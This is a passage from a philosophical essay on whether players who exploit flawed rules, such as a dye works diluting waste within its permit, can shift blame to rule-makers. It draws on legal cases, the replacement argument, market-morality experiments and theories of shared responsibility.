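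Literal rules are also less certain than they look. When judges follow only the wording of a law, the legislature has to keep amending it, and each amendment gives advisers new wording to search for loopholes. The law becomes longer and harder for ordinary people to understand, which adds to the advantage Schneier thinks the rich have in finding loopholes.

These answers are less convincing for Apple, which had asked the tax authority and got a reply. The EU courts expect a careful company to check that its government has told the Commission about any aid, but few people in 1991 would have thought of a tax ruling as aid. The Commission itself often misjudged the law, losing similar cases over tax rulings for Starbucks, Fiat and Amazon before it won against Apple.

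Judges can limit this uncertainty by reading anti-abuse rules narrowly, as the English Court of Appeal did in 2026. An Irish company had bought a debt claim against the failed bank Lehman Brothers, and a tax treaty exempted the interest from British tax. The tax authority, HMRC, argued that the buyer must have been taking advantage of the treaty because the purchase made no economic sense without the exemption. The court ruled against HMRC, as both lower tribunals had. According to Solicitors Journal's *HMRC v Burlington Loan Management*, the court held that taking advantage of an exemption means more than benefiting from it.

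### When one party makes an opening and another uses it

Courts also have to divide responsibility when one person's carelessness gives another the chance to do harm. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal scholars H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré described the principle that English-speaking courts generally follow. If the second person freely and deliberately takes that chance, knowing what they are doing, their "intervening act" normally breaks the causal link between the first person's conduct and the harm.

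In one of their examples, a man throws a lighted cigarette into some bracken. If an ordinary breeze spreads the fire to a forest, he has caused the forest fire. But if the flames are dying out when a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, the stranger has caused the forest fire. The stranger's act has this effect only if it is free and informed. In the dye case, the newly hired operator opened the valve without knowing what was in the tank, so his act doesn't break the link between the manager's decision and the dead fish.

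The main exception applies when the first person had a duty to guard against what the second person did. In *Stansbie v Troman*, an English case from 1948, a decorator working alone in a house left the front door unlocked when he went out to buy wallpaper, and a thief took the owner's jewellery. The decorator had to pay for it, because he should have locked the door to keep thieves out. In 1970 the House of Lords held that the Home Office could be liable to the owner of a yacht damaged by young offenders who escaped while their guards slept. But in 1987 it cleared Littlewoods, a retailer that had left a cinema empty, after vandals started a fire there that spread to neighbouring buildings. Littlewoods had not known that anyone was lighting fires inside.

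In each of these cases, as with the neglected heating controller, the first person's failure did not excuse the second. The rules-of-the-game defence reverses this principle by clearing the person who deliberately used the opening and blaming whoever left it. Under the courts' usual reasoning, the dye works manager caused the fish's deaths. The river authority might also have caused them if it had a duty to protect the fish farmer from such discharges, but that would not excuse the manager.

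A permit often settles only what a company owes the regulator, not what it owes its neighbours, so the manager's permit may not show that he, unlike the thief, stayed within the law. People living near a landfill site in Hertfordshire sued its operator, Biffa, over the smell. Biffa argued that it had complied with its waste permit, but in 2012 the Court of Appeal held that this was no defence to a claim for nuisance, the legal wrong of unreasonably interfering with a neighbour's use of land. The fish farmer might therefore have a claim against the dye works even though its discharge was within the permit.

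### Why rule-makers are rarely liable in court

The fish farmer would find it much harder to sue the people who wrote the rules. British courts cannot hold members of Parliament liable for how they vote, and the US Constitution gives members of Congress similar protection. The US government lets people sue it for many kinds of negligence, but not for decisions that involve policy choices. Statutes often protect regulators too.

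There are good reasons not to make legislatures and regulators compensate people for harm their rules fail to prevent. A law usually balances several interests, and voters have chosen legislators, not judges, to decide how much weight each should get. A regulator that had to pay for every harm it failed to prevent might refuse permits to safe factories as well as dangerous ones. An enormous number of people could claim compensation, and taxpayers, including the victims, would have to pay for it.

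Rule-makers' legal protection from lawsuits has limits. A baby named Kevan Berkovitz caught polio from a vaccine in 1979, and his family alleged that officials had licensed it without receiving test results that the rules required. In 1988 the US Supreme Court let the claim proceed, because officials have no discretion to ignore a mandatory rule. In the EU, a government may have to compensate people if its legislature seriously breaches EU law. Britain had to compensate Spanish trawler owners after Parliament passed an Act in 1988 that unlawfully kept their boats from fishing under the British flag.

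None of the reasons for giving rule-makers immunity depends on their having acted well. A diplomat who kills a pedestrian by driving drunk may be immune from prosecution but is still at fault. The Bank of England had a similar protection when the bank BCCI collapsed in 1991 after years of fraud. An official inquiry the next year criticised the Bank of England's supervision of BCCI, but the Bank was immune from claims for mere negligence, so depositors and liquidators had to prove that its officials had acted in bad faith. They abandoned their case in 2005, after a trial that had lasted nearly two years, and the Bank paid them nothing, although the inquiry's criticisms still stood.

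## Competitive pressure: the argument that someone else would have done it

Premise 3 of the rules-of-the-game defence is that someone else would have done it. People in politics and business often argue this way, though a burglar can't escape conviction by showing that another burglar was about to enter through the same unlocked door. In October 2016 British MPs debated a motion to suspend arms sales to Saudi Arabia because of alleged war crimes in Yemen. Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, answered that other Western countries would rapidly take Britain's place, with "nothing like the same compunctions or criteria or respect for humanitarian law". *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) gives his reply as an example of what economists call the replacement logic.

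### Three claims that people run together

Johnson claimed that Yemenis would be no safer if Britain stopped selling weapons to the Saudis, because somebody else would supply them. He also claimed that Yemenis would be less safe, because the new supplier would care less about how the Saudis used the weapons. Businesses often add that holding back would cost them too much. The three claims need different evidence and support different conclusions.

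| Claim | What has to be true | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Holding back would change nothing | A rival would certainly step in and do as much harm | The act added no harm |
| Holding back would make things worse | A rival would probably step in and do more harm | The act reduced the expected harm |
| Holding back would cost me too much | The player would suffer a severe loss | The player has an excuse, at most |

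The claim about cost concerns the player, not the victims, so it cannot show that the act was harmless. A dye works might save every fish by treating its waste and go bankrupt as a result. A rich arms manufacturer could easily afford to turn down a contract, even if a rival would sign it the next day.

Someone can also accept that another person would have done the same thing and still deny that this excuses what they did. Andrew Fastow, Enron's chief financial officer, went to prison for his part in hiding the company's losses. Falk and colleagues quote him as saying that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it".

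### George the chemist

The philosopher Bernard Williams gives the best-known example of the claim that refusing would make things worse in *A critique of utilitarianism* (1973). He imagines George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. George is in poor health and has small children, and his wife has to support the family. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons. The colleague doesn't like them either, but knows that if George refuses, the job will go to another young chemist, who has no scruples and will pursue the research with more zeal.

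A utilitarian judges acts only by how much good or harm results from them, and so would tell George to take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive later. Williams thought this was the wrong answer for two reasons. First, utilitarianism makes people responsible for too much, including what others do. George would be as answerable for the other chemist's work, which he could have prevented, as for his own. Second, utilitarianism disregards George's integrity. His opposition to these weapons is one of the commitments that make his life his own, and utilitarianism requires him to drop it whenever somebody else's plans make that useful.

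The people the weapons might kill could object that George is keeping his integrity at the risk of their lives. Williams's argument is more convincing as a reason why George may refuse than as a reason to blame him if he accepts. But it doesn't help the manager of the dye works, because if what a person does differs importantly from what others would do, the manager has to answer for his own discharge, whatever his rival intended.

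### The argument in numbers

Suppose a player is about to do harm *h*. If the player holds back, there is a probability *p* that someone else will step in and do harm *k*. The expected harm is therefore *h* if the player acts and *p* × *k* if the player doesn't, and the player's net contribution is the difference:

net contribution = *h* − *p* × *k*

George would work without enthusiasm, so suppose he would bring a new weapon forward by 4 months, while the other chemist would bring it forward by 12. If George refuses, there is a 90% chance that the laboratory will hire the other chemist and a 10% chance that it will leave the post empty. Refusing would therefore bring the weapon forward by an expected 10.8 months (0.9 × 12), which is 6.8 months more than if George took the job, so the argument succeeds in his case.

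The argument fails for the dye works. Suppose the manager's diluted waste does £300,000 of damage to the fish farm. If he treated the waste, he would have to charge more, and his rival would have a 50% chance of taking his customers. The rival has little spare capacity, so its extra waste would do only £200,000 of damage. The manager's net contribution to the damage is therefore £300,000 − 0.5 × £200,000, or £200,000. Even if the rival were certain to take his customers, it would be £100,000.

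The argument succeeds only if *p*, the probability that someone else would replace the player, is at least *h* ÷ *k*, the harm the player does divided by the harm the replacement would do. For George, this is 4 ÷ 12, so he needs only a one-in-three chance that the other chemist would replace him. If the replacement would do exactly as much harm as the player, *p* must be 1, and any doubt leaves the player responsible for some of the harm. If the replacement would do less harm, the argument fails however likely the replacement is.

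### What the sum leaves out

The formula is easy to misapply because "someone else will do it" can mean "instead of me" or "as well as me". The laboratory has one post, so George keeps the other chemist out by taking it. Most markets have no such limit, so a second dye works can open on a river without the first one closing. The relevant *p* is the chance that the player's move prevents someone else from making it, which may be close to zero even when rivals are certain to make the same move. When a seller leaves a market, rivals usually replace only part of its sales, because the price rises and some customers buy less.

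A player who joins a race may also speed it up. Suppose a careful arms company expects its new missile to kill 40 civilians. If it stays out, there is a 90% chance that a less careful company will build one that kills 60, for an expected 54 deaths. Going ahead therefore seems to save 14 lives. But if the company's decision persuades two other manufacturers to develop missiles that kill 10 people each, going ahead results in 6 more deaths than staying out. Critics make the same objection to AI companies that say they joined the race to make it safer.

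In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, the philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) called feedback of this kind a spiral and gave the example of a run on a currency, in which falling confidence puts off buyers and the lack of buyers lowers confidence further. Glover was defending the view that only consequences matter, and he found the replacement argument hard to refute on that view. Somebody will always take a job as a hired killer, so *p* is about 1, *h* equals *k*, and the killer's net contribution is about zero.

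His main answer was to count the side effects. A scientist who turns down weapons research can look for more useful work, which the other applicants might not have done. Refusing on principle may also make such research slightly less respectable among colleagues, whereas a disappointed applicant would only complain about the job market. And a scientist who takes the job intending to work slowly has to lie for years, which may corrupt the rest of his life.

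Glover admitted that side effects do not always make it wrong to take the job. An obscure scientist with a large family, no influence and no other prospects might still be right to accept it. According to *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of teaching notes from Pomona College, he also recognised that general belief in the acceptability of harmless-seeming wrongs would have bad consequences, because people would use the idea to rationalise terrible behaviour.

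They could do so easily because the player usually supplies the estimates. A manager who wants to dilute his waste has a motive to think his rival is unscrupulous. Once he has acted, nobody finds out what the rival would have done, so nobody can check his estimate of *p*.

### Harm that people do together

The formula also has a problem when many people each contribute a little to a harm. In Glover's example, 100 armed bandits raid a village where 100 people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's meal. The bandits then have moral doubts, so when they return a week later, each takes one bean from every villager's bowl. Each bowl holds 100 beans, so the villagers lose their whole lunch again, but each bandit believes he has harmed nobody because no villager can notice the loss of one bean.

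Glover concluded that an imperceptible share of a perceptible harm counts as a fraction of that harm, not as zero. By this principle, each bandit has taken 100 beans, which is one lunch. The principle covers harms that build up gradually, like most pollution, but not harms that have a sharp threshold. If fish die once the dye reaches a certain concentration, and the rival's waste alone pushes it past that level, the manager's waste kills no additional fish.

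In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) imagines that X and Y shoot him at the same moment and that either shot alone would have killed him. Given what the other does, neither makes any difference, so anyone who looks only at the effects of single acts must conclude that neither does wrong. Parfit calls this absurd. He argues that an act that harms no one may still be wrong if it is one of a set of acts that together cause harm.

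This needs a limit, since almost anyone could be added to a group. In Parfit's example, he would not have died if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire had nothing to do with the death. Parfit therefore counts only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. In the dye case, if both managers discharge waste and either plant's waste alone would have killed the fish, that group is the two managers. Each acts wrongly and cannot defend himself by saying that the other's waste would have killed the fish anyway.

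Parfit also describes a case in which the replacement argument works. X has tricked him into drinking a poison that will soon kill him painfully. Y can save another person's life, but only in a way that kills Parfit immediately and painlessly. X alone is to blame for the death, and Parfit thinks Y should act, because doing so saves someone else without making Parfit worse off.

Parfit's principle doesn't clearly apply to George. If George takes the job, the other chemist never works on the weapon, so the two of them have not harmed anyone together. Parfit's reply is more effective against players who all exploit a rule and each cite the others as an excuse than against someone who takes a job that a worse person would otherwise have taken.

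### Asking for a stricter rule while using the present one

Some players admit that the rules are bad and promise to obey better ones once they apply to everybody. In August 2011 the investor Warren Buffett wrote in the New York Times that he had paid $6.9 million in federal tax the year before. That was 17.4% of his taxable income, while the other 20 people in his office had paid an average of 36%. He asked Congress to raise taxes on the very rich, but critics told him to make a voluntary payment to the Treasury instead.

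At 36%, Buffett would have paid about $7.4 million more. The federal deficit that year was about $1.3 trillion, roughly 175,000 times as much. His best answer to the critics, though, is that he wasn't being a hypocrite. A hypocrite exempts himself from a standard he holds other people to, or pretends to have beliefs he lacks. Buffett had said that Congress should make all rich people pay more, including him, not that they should make voluntary payments.

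In *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000), the Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen wrote about people, including himself, who think inequality is unjust but keep far more than an equal share. They often say that anything they gave would be too little to matter. Glover called this reasoning an illusion of scale, because saving one person from hunger matters just as much to that person even if the famine continues. They may also say that redistribution is the state's job. But if they want the state to act because poor people should have more, that reason still applies when the state does nothing.

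Cohen also considered a better excuse, that giving away a fortune voluntarily is harder to bear than being taxed. Someone who gives alone falls behind friends and neighbours, whereas a tax would bring all of them down together. This is a version of the claim about cost, and it may reduce the blame for keeping the money without showing that keeping it is right.

The answer depends partly on whether the rule does any good when one person follows it alone. Someone who thinks the country should drive on the other side of the road must keep to the present side until everyone changes. But if the manager treats his waste, he saves fish even if nobody else does the same, as long as his rival doesn't take over his customers. Campaigning for a cap while diluting doesn't necessarily make him a hypocrite, but he could do some good by treating his waste before there is a cap. Buffett falls somewhere between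 the two. An extra $7.4 million would have paid for something, though he had already pledged more than 99% of his wealth to charity.

Using the rules can also help or hurt a campaign to change them. Glover thought that a weapons scientist who campaigned against weapons research would persuade few people, even if his reasoning was sound, because most would see him as a hypocrite. Buffett, however, was persuasive partly because he could publish his own tax bill.

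### Experiments with mice and money

Falk and Szech (2013), in *Morals and Markets*, tested whether people care less about harm when they trade. They offered participants money to let a healthy laboratory mouse be killed. The mice were surplus animals that would all have died without the experiment, and the experimenters gassed only those that participants gave up. Draxler (2013), in *Markets Make Us Less Moral*, reports that 46% of the 124 people who decided alone accepted €10 or less for a mouse's death.

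Other participants became buyers and sellers. If a seller and a buyer agreed on how to split €20, each got their share and the mouse died. In markets with one seller and one buyer, 72% of sellers accepted €10 or less. In a market with nine sellers and seven buyers, 76% did, and prices fell sharply. The University of Bonn's statement, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), suggests that traders share their guilt and see others breaking moral norms. In larger markets they can also tell themselves, "If I don't buy or sell now, someone else will."

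The excuse that someone else would have done it can't explain most of the difference, since a seller with only one possible buyer could save the mouse by refusing. The falling prices are also weak evidence, because Sutter and co-authors found in a similar experiment that prices depended mainly on the relative numbers of buyers and sellers, whether or not trading did any harm.

Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, also noticed that the people who decided alone chose once, whereas the traders had ten rounds. They therefore ran both kinds of experiment with one round and with ten. Instead of a mouse's life, participants could give up a donation of 60 Swiss francs, enough to pay for an operation for a leprosy patient in India. The table gives the share of participants who were willing to give it up for 10 francs or less. In the ten-round versions,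 it counts everyone who was willing in at least one round.

| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No market | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

The market made no significant difference in either column, but repetition made a large one. Part of that comes from the counting, since ten rounds give a person ten chances to lapse. But when the researchers used each person's median price instead, the ten-round figures were still about 57%, with or without a market. Participants may have felt that a generous choice in one round entitled them to a selfish one in another. The study removes the best-known evidence that markets weaken moral restraint, though it doesn't prove that they never do.

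### When a choice is unlikely to be decisive

Falk, Neuber and Szech tested the replacement argument more directly. In their experiment, 124 people decided alone whether to take €10 and let one mouse die, and 46.0% did. Another 128 people made the same choice in groups of eight, without seeing what the others chose. If even one member of a group took the money, all eight of its mice died. In these groups, 58.6% of people took the money, and all the mice died.

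The result illustrates Parfit's point well. With 58.6% of people taking the money, the chance that all seven others in a group would refuse it was only about 1 in 480. By the formula, each person who took the money added an expected 8 ÷ 480 deaths, or one sixtieth of a death. About 75 people took it, so their net contributions add up to little more than one death. Yet 128 mice died, so considering each choice only on its own leaves out almost all of the deaths.

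The result was similar when people chose between €10 for themselves and €15 for a children's cancer charity. The share who took the money rose from 39.7% among people deciding alone to 58.3% in groups. When group members chose one after another and could see that somebody had already destroyed the donation, about 95% of those who followed took the money.

Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024), in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, found a much larger effect in markets where any one trader could supply or buy everything, so that nobody could prevent a trade by abstaining. In those markets, 83% of participants attempted trades that earned them very little and cancelled donations for measles vaccines, compared with 16% in markets where each person could trade only one unit and 32% where each could trade three.

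In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) had 45 research teams each design a test of whether competition affects moral behaviour, with 18,123 participants in all. On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, but the results varied so widely between designs that no single experiment can reliably show how large these effects are.

The experiments give mixed evidence on whether people exaggerate *p* to excuse themselves. In the charity groups, almost everyone overestimated the chance that their own choice would be decisive, and so underestimated *p*. Observers with no stake in the choice made similar estimates. But Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, report preliminary results that point the other way. They surveyed 2,414 Germans and told some of them that if they didn't take a flight or buy a T-shirt, someone else might. These people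 chose the high-carbon option more often and also expected more of the other participants to choose it. A manager who has spent months justifying his decision to colleagues may be more like the Germans who heard the excuse than like a student making a quick guess.

### Why behaviour does not settle who is to blame

These experiments show that people are more willing to do harm when they think it will happen anyway, but not that they think this makes it right. Ziegler and colleagues asked participants how acceptable the trades were and got similar answers for every kind of market. The people who traded most freely were therefore acting against a norm they still recognised.

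A clear norm may sometimes restrain people. Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, found signs that when society plainly condemns an act, people rely less on the excuse that someone else would have done it. Their results are hard to reconcile with those of Ziegler and colleagues, whose participants made trades they disapproved of.

If most ordinary people would give in to the same temptation, it seems unfair to blame one of them harshly. But that is only a reason to blame each person less, and many of those who gave in could easily have refused. The experiments tested the claim that holding back would change nothing, not the claim that it would cost too much, since refusing would have cost the participants who took the money only €10. In the mouse experiment, 17.9% of the people who were certain that their choice could not save the animals still turned the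 money down.

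## What rule-makers answer for, and how responsibility is shared

According to premise 4, the rule-makers could have foreseen and prevented the harm. The conclusion, in step 5, is that they are to blame and the player is not. But premise 4 doesn't settle whether the rule-makers acted badly, because a rule-maker can foresee a harm, have some means of preventing it and still be right to leave the rule alone. Their legal immunity doesn't settle it either.

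### When a rule-maker is at fault

A rule-maker is at fault for a harm that someone else does when four conditions hold:

1. It had authority over the rule.
2. It could reasonably have expected players to exploit the rule.
3. It had a workable remedy, meaning one that would have prevented the harm without doing more damage elsewhere.
4. It failed to use that remedy.

Suppose an inspector visits the dye works in March, sees the staff pumping clean water into the waste tank and tells the board of the river authority that the permit has no cap on volume. The board can amend a permit at a month's notice, and a flow meter costs £5,000. The board puts off a decision until autumn, and the fish die in July. All four conditions hold here, but they would not all hold if only a government ministry could amend permits, or if no meter could measure the flow.

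How serious a rule-maker's fault is depends partly on what it knew. In a chapter on military AI, Devitt (2022) calls an action reckless when a person can foresee harm but does nothing to prevent it, and negligent when they do not consider its probable harmful consequences. The board was reckless after March. Before the inspector's visit it was at most negligent, and only if a competent board would have thought about what a dye works could do with such a permit.

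### A bad rule, a known gap and a rule nobody enforces

Rule-makers are at fault for a bad rule if a competent drafter would have noticed the problem beforehand. The organisers of the 1994 Caribbean Cup had little excuse for theirs, since anyone who worked through a few scores near the margin a team needed would have seen that the rule could give that team a reason to score an own goal. The drafters of a tax code have a much better excuse, because it contains thousands of interacting provisions.

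Rule-makers cannot plead ignorance when they knowingly leave a gap open. In October 2014 Ireland announced that it would end the "double Irish", the kind of arrangement that took Google's profits to Bermuda. It barred new companies from using the arrangement from January 2015 but let existing users continue until the end of 2020. Companies need some time to reorganise, and Ireland had reason to fear that they would leave, but it deliberately kept the gap open for those six years. The delay also strengthened the companies' claim to be acting within the rules. But if Applbaum is correct that an act can be wrong even when it is not wrong to allow it, the delay did not show that the companies were right to use the arrangement.

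Bernard Madoff, a New York fund manager, broke a good rule against fraud by paying his earlier investors with later investors' money. In 2009 the inspector general of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, reported that the commission had received six substantive complaints about Madoff's business since 1992. Its staff never checked with an independent third party whether he had made the trades he claimed. Bad enforcement doesn't give Madoff a rules-of-the-game defence, because premise 1 is false of anyone who breaks the rule, but it can give honest competitors a complaint against the regulator.

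The people who failed to enforce a rule may not be the ones most at fault. If a river authority has two inspectors for four hundred permits, the legislature that set its budget may bear more of the blame.

### Testing the rule-makers' excuses

Rule-makers often say that nobody could have thought of the exploit, but this excuse is valid only until someone uses the exploit in public. Until then, Anderson's arithmetic about software flaws supports it, since even a diligent maker will miss most of the flaws. The Badminton World Federation could perhaps have said on the morning of 31 July 2012 that it had not expected Olympic players to try to lose, but it could not have said so at the next Games. A rule-maker that knows it will miss flaws also has a duty to watch for exploits and to keep some means of revising the rule quickly.

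Another excuse is that a stricter rule would be too expensive or have bad side effects. Sometimes this is right. Football's lawmakers, for example, had reason to fear that awarding a goal for a handball on the line would encourage diving. Suppose that meters at all four hundred sites would cost £2 million, while the only likely damage is £300,000 at one fish farm. The authority is right not to require meters everywhere, but it could require one at the dye works upstream of the farm for £5,000. The excuse works only if the rule-maker has looked for cheaper or less harmful remedies. Even then, leaving the gap open puts the loss on the fish farmer, who can reasonably ask why he should bear it for everyone else's convenience.

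Officials also say that someone else had the power to fix the rule. Britain's tax treaties gave it some grounds for saying this about multinationals, but the 2012 hearings showed how easily each party can use this excuse to blame another. The tax authority pointed to the law, and Google pointed to the politicians who made it. A body that can't change a rule can usually warn the one that can. If the river authority sends the ministry a clear report about the permit, the authority has a good excuse from then on, and the ministry can no longer claim ignorance.

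Divided authority can also mean that one body has two conflicting jobs. Porter and colleagues propose that a duty is fairly assigned only if it doesn't conflict with the holder's other duties. They give the example of an engineer whose deadline conflicts with the duty to make a product acceptably safe. A regulator required by statute both to promote and to police an industry is in a similar position, and whoever wrote the statute bears part of the fault.

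### The problem of many hands

Even when a public body is clearly at fault, it may be hard to say who in it is to blame, because so many people contribute to a government decision that each can point to the others. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article on public officials.

Thompson rejected two simple answers. The first is to blame whoever is at the top, but that person often did not know what subordinates were doing, and leaders who announce that they "take full responsibility" frequently suffer nothing for it. The second is to blame the organisation as a whole, but this treats the official who suppressed a warning the same as the one who wrote it.

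He preferred to judge each official separately, asking whether their acts or omissions contributed to the outcome and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. An official isn't excused because a colleague would have done the same, or because he only gave advice. In the dye case, the inspector who reported the gap is blameless. The chair who kept it off the agenda is more to blame than the member who should have read the papers but didn't.

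This requires a record of who knew what, and bodies that expect blame have a motive not to keep one. Thompson later suggested making particular people responsible for the design of an organisation's procedures. The river authority could require one named official to review every permit each year, so that the next time a gap goes unnoticed, it will be clear who should have found it.

### Why blame is not a pie

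Step 5 clears the player only if blame is a fixed total, so that more for the authority means less for the manager. The dye case gives no reason to believe this, and the manager and the board can each be fully at fault. The manager knew about the fish farm and discharged the waste anyway. If the board had been blameless because the inspector fell ill and never reported, the manager would have done the same thing with the same knowledge. The board's delay was just as bad whether the manager turned out to be ruthless or merely weak.

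One party's conduct can still reduce another's blame by changing what the other knew or could do. If the authority had assured the manager that the river could absorb any amount of diluted dye, he would have had a partial excuse. He would be less to blame because the authority had misled him, not because blaming the authority leaves less blame for him.

The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), offer a way of measuring how responsibility varies with the number of people involved. Take one person whose choice contributed to an outcome. Count the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for that person's choice to decide the outcome, and call it *k*. Then:

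degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (1 + *k*)

If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, any one of the six could have changed the result by switching, so *k* is 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five voters would have to switch, making it 6–5, before any one of the remaining six could change the result by switching. So *k* is 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6. For a vote of 1001–0, each voter's degree is 1/501.

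These degrees don't have to add up to 1 either. In the 6–5 election, each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1, for a total of 6. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, remarks that although the degree is between 0 and 1, it doesn't behave like a probability.

In the dye case, the fish would have lived if the authority had capped the volume and the manager had obeyed, or if the manager had treated his waste. Each could have prevented the deaths alone, so each has a degree of 1. If nine other works had also diluted their waste, and any one of the ten would have killed the fish, the manager's degree would fall to 1/10, but the authority's would still be 1 because a cap would have stopped them all.

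This measure leaves out too much to support the defence. Chockler and Halpern say they deliberately left out intentions and the alternatives a person had, both of which matter morally. The formula gives each of the two people who shoot Parfit at the same moment a degree of responsibility of only 1/2, but Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, takes it as obvious that each assassin in such a case is responsible for the death. The manager's 1/10 likewise measures how far his choice was from being decisive, not how much he is to blame compared with a lone polluter.

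The formula also assigns little responsibility to individual members of large bodies. If the authority's board has eleven members and votes unanimously to leave the permit alone, the authority as a whole has a degree of 1, but each member has only 1/6. In a unanimous assembly of 1,001, each would have 1/501. A member could even lower his own degree by persuading colleagues to vote with him, though lobbying for a bad decision ought to make him more responsible for it.

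Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected before acting. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and nobody knows which rifle has the only live bullet, the one who fires it is fully responsible for the death, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A board member who thinks a 6–5 vote and an 11–0 vote are equally likely has a degree of blame of 7/12, the average of the degrees of responsibility for the two votes (1 and 1/6). The definition can use either what people believed or should have believed. A member who never opened the inspector's report has a degree of blame of zero on the first version and a high one on the second. The second version is better for people whose job is to read reports.

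### How people punish someone who delegates

People may treat blame as something one person can pass to another, whether or not they should. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested this with students in Zurich. Each group of four had 20 points to divide. A fair split gave everyone 5 points, while an unfair one gave 9 each to the first and second players and 1 each to the two receivers. The first player could choose a split or hand the choice to the second player, who then had to make it. Afterwards, one receiver could spend a point to take up to seven points from the others.

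The researchers also ran versions in which the first player could delegate only to a die, or could not choose the unfair split directly. The table shows the average number of points receivers took away after an unfair split.

| How the unfair split came about | From the first player | From the second player |
|---|---|---|
| The first player chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The first player delegated and the second chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
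| The first player delegated to a die, which produced it | 2.98 | 0.68 |
| The first player could only be fair or delegate, and the second chose it | 1.53 | 2.85 |

Delegating cut the first player's punishment by more than two thirds. The students expected this, as 17% of first players delegated when receivers could not punish anyone and 56% did when receivers could. Delegating also earned the most, averaging 5.93 points against 4.80 for being fair and 4.73 for being unfair. When other students played ten rounds, receivers did not learn to punish delegators more, and delegation rose from 53% of choices in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

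The table's last row is the closest to rule-making, since the first player could prevent the harm or leave someone else free to do it, but could not do it directly. Receivers punished both players, but took nearly twice as many points from the one who did the harm as from the one who allowed it. Bartling and Fischbacher suggest measuring each player's responsibility by how much that player's move raised the chance of an unfair split. In the main version, given how people actually played, the chance was about 39% at the start and 40% after a first player delegated. It reached 100% when the second player chose the unfair split. By that measure the delegator was responsible for only about 2% of the rise, yet received a quarter of the two players' punishment. Receivers seem to have punished the first player for not guaranteeing a fair split when he could have.

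The experiment can't show that people think of blame as a fixed quantity, because a receiver who had used all seven points could punish one player more only by punishing another less. The first player also profited from the unfair split, whereas a river authority normally would not. But the experiment does suggest why politicians like to delegate. Bartling and Fischbacher cite the political scientist Morris Fiorina, who argued in 1982 that legislators give agencies vague mandates to avoid or disguise their own responsibility for the results.

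### Whether institutions carry the burden of justice

Some philosophers defend a division of labour between rules and people that could make step 5 seem more defensible. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls took the main subject of justice to be society's basic structure, meaning its constitution, economic system and other major institutions. He later explained that even fair transactions can add up over time to an unfair result, which no individual can see or correct. He thought institutions such as taxation should correct it, leaving people free to pursue their own ends within the rules. Heath's view that firms can concentrate on efficiency while the state redistributes is a version of this division.

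G. A. Cohen replied that having just rules is not enough if people use them unjustly. Rawls allowed inequalities that benefit the worst off, such as high pay that persuades talented people to work harder. Cohen asked why they need persuading. If a surgeon would be happy to work full time for £80,000 but cuts her hours unless she gets £200,000, the inequality is necessary only because she makes it so. He compared her to a kidnapper who argues that children should be with their parents, that the parents will get their child back only if they pay, and that they should therefore pay. The argument may be sound when a friend of the family makes it, but the kidnapper can't use it to justify himself, because he is the reason the parents must pay to get their child back. The dye works manager is in the same position if he tells the authority that a cap would close the plant, when the plant would still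 make a profit and he would prefer a larger one.

Rawls's defenders answer that a rule of justice must be public, so that people can tell whether others are following it. Others can check whether the surgeon has paid her tax, but not what pay she would really have accepted. This makes Cohen's standard very hard to enforce, but the surgeon can more easily apply it to herself, because she knows what pay she would have accepted.

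Liam Murphy attacked the division more generally in a 1998 article, "Institutions and the Demands of Justice". He saw institutions as tools that people use to achieve justice, so he thought the principles for judging institutions should apply to people too. His argument is strongest where institutions are bad. Suppose a rich woman lives under a government that neglects its poor. Murphy objected that if her only duty were to promote better institutions, she would have to spend her money on a hopeless campaign for reform even if the same money could feed a thousand people now.

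The dispute is about who must make the distribution of wealth fair, so it matters for Google's tax bill but hardly for the dead fish. Rawls held that everyone has a natural duty not to harm others, whatever the institutions are. He also recognised a duty to help establish just institutions when one can do so without much sacrifice. So even on his account, a player who could easily support a better rule cannot justifiably say that rules are someone else's job.

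### Young's social connection model

In *Responsibility for Justice*, published posthumously in 2011, the political philosopher Iris Marion Young discussed harms that may have no identifiable culprit. Her example is Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat when a developer buys the building. She can't afford anything near her work, spends her savings on a car to commute from farther away, and then lacks the deposit for a new flat. The landlord, the developer and the letting agents have all acted legally and, for the most part, decently, but Sandy and her children face homelessness.

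Young thought that people who take part in the processes behind such an outcome share a forward-looking responsibility to change them, whether or not they are at fault. She called this the social connection model. Since nobody can take on every injustice, she gave four grounds for deciding who should do what. Her main case was the sweatshops that make cheap clothes:

- **Power.** Large retailers can influence conditions in the factories far more than a single shopper can.
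- **Privilege.** Shoppers who benefit from low prices, and can afford to pay more, have a greater duty than those who can't.
- **Interest.** The workers have the most to gain from change, so they share the responsibility even though they are its victims.
- **Collective ability.** Unions, churches and student groups are already organised and can act together at less cost.

In the river example, the authority has the power, and the customers who buy cheap dye have the privilege. The fish farmer has the interest and should at least complain, while an anglers' club may be best able to campaign.

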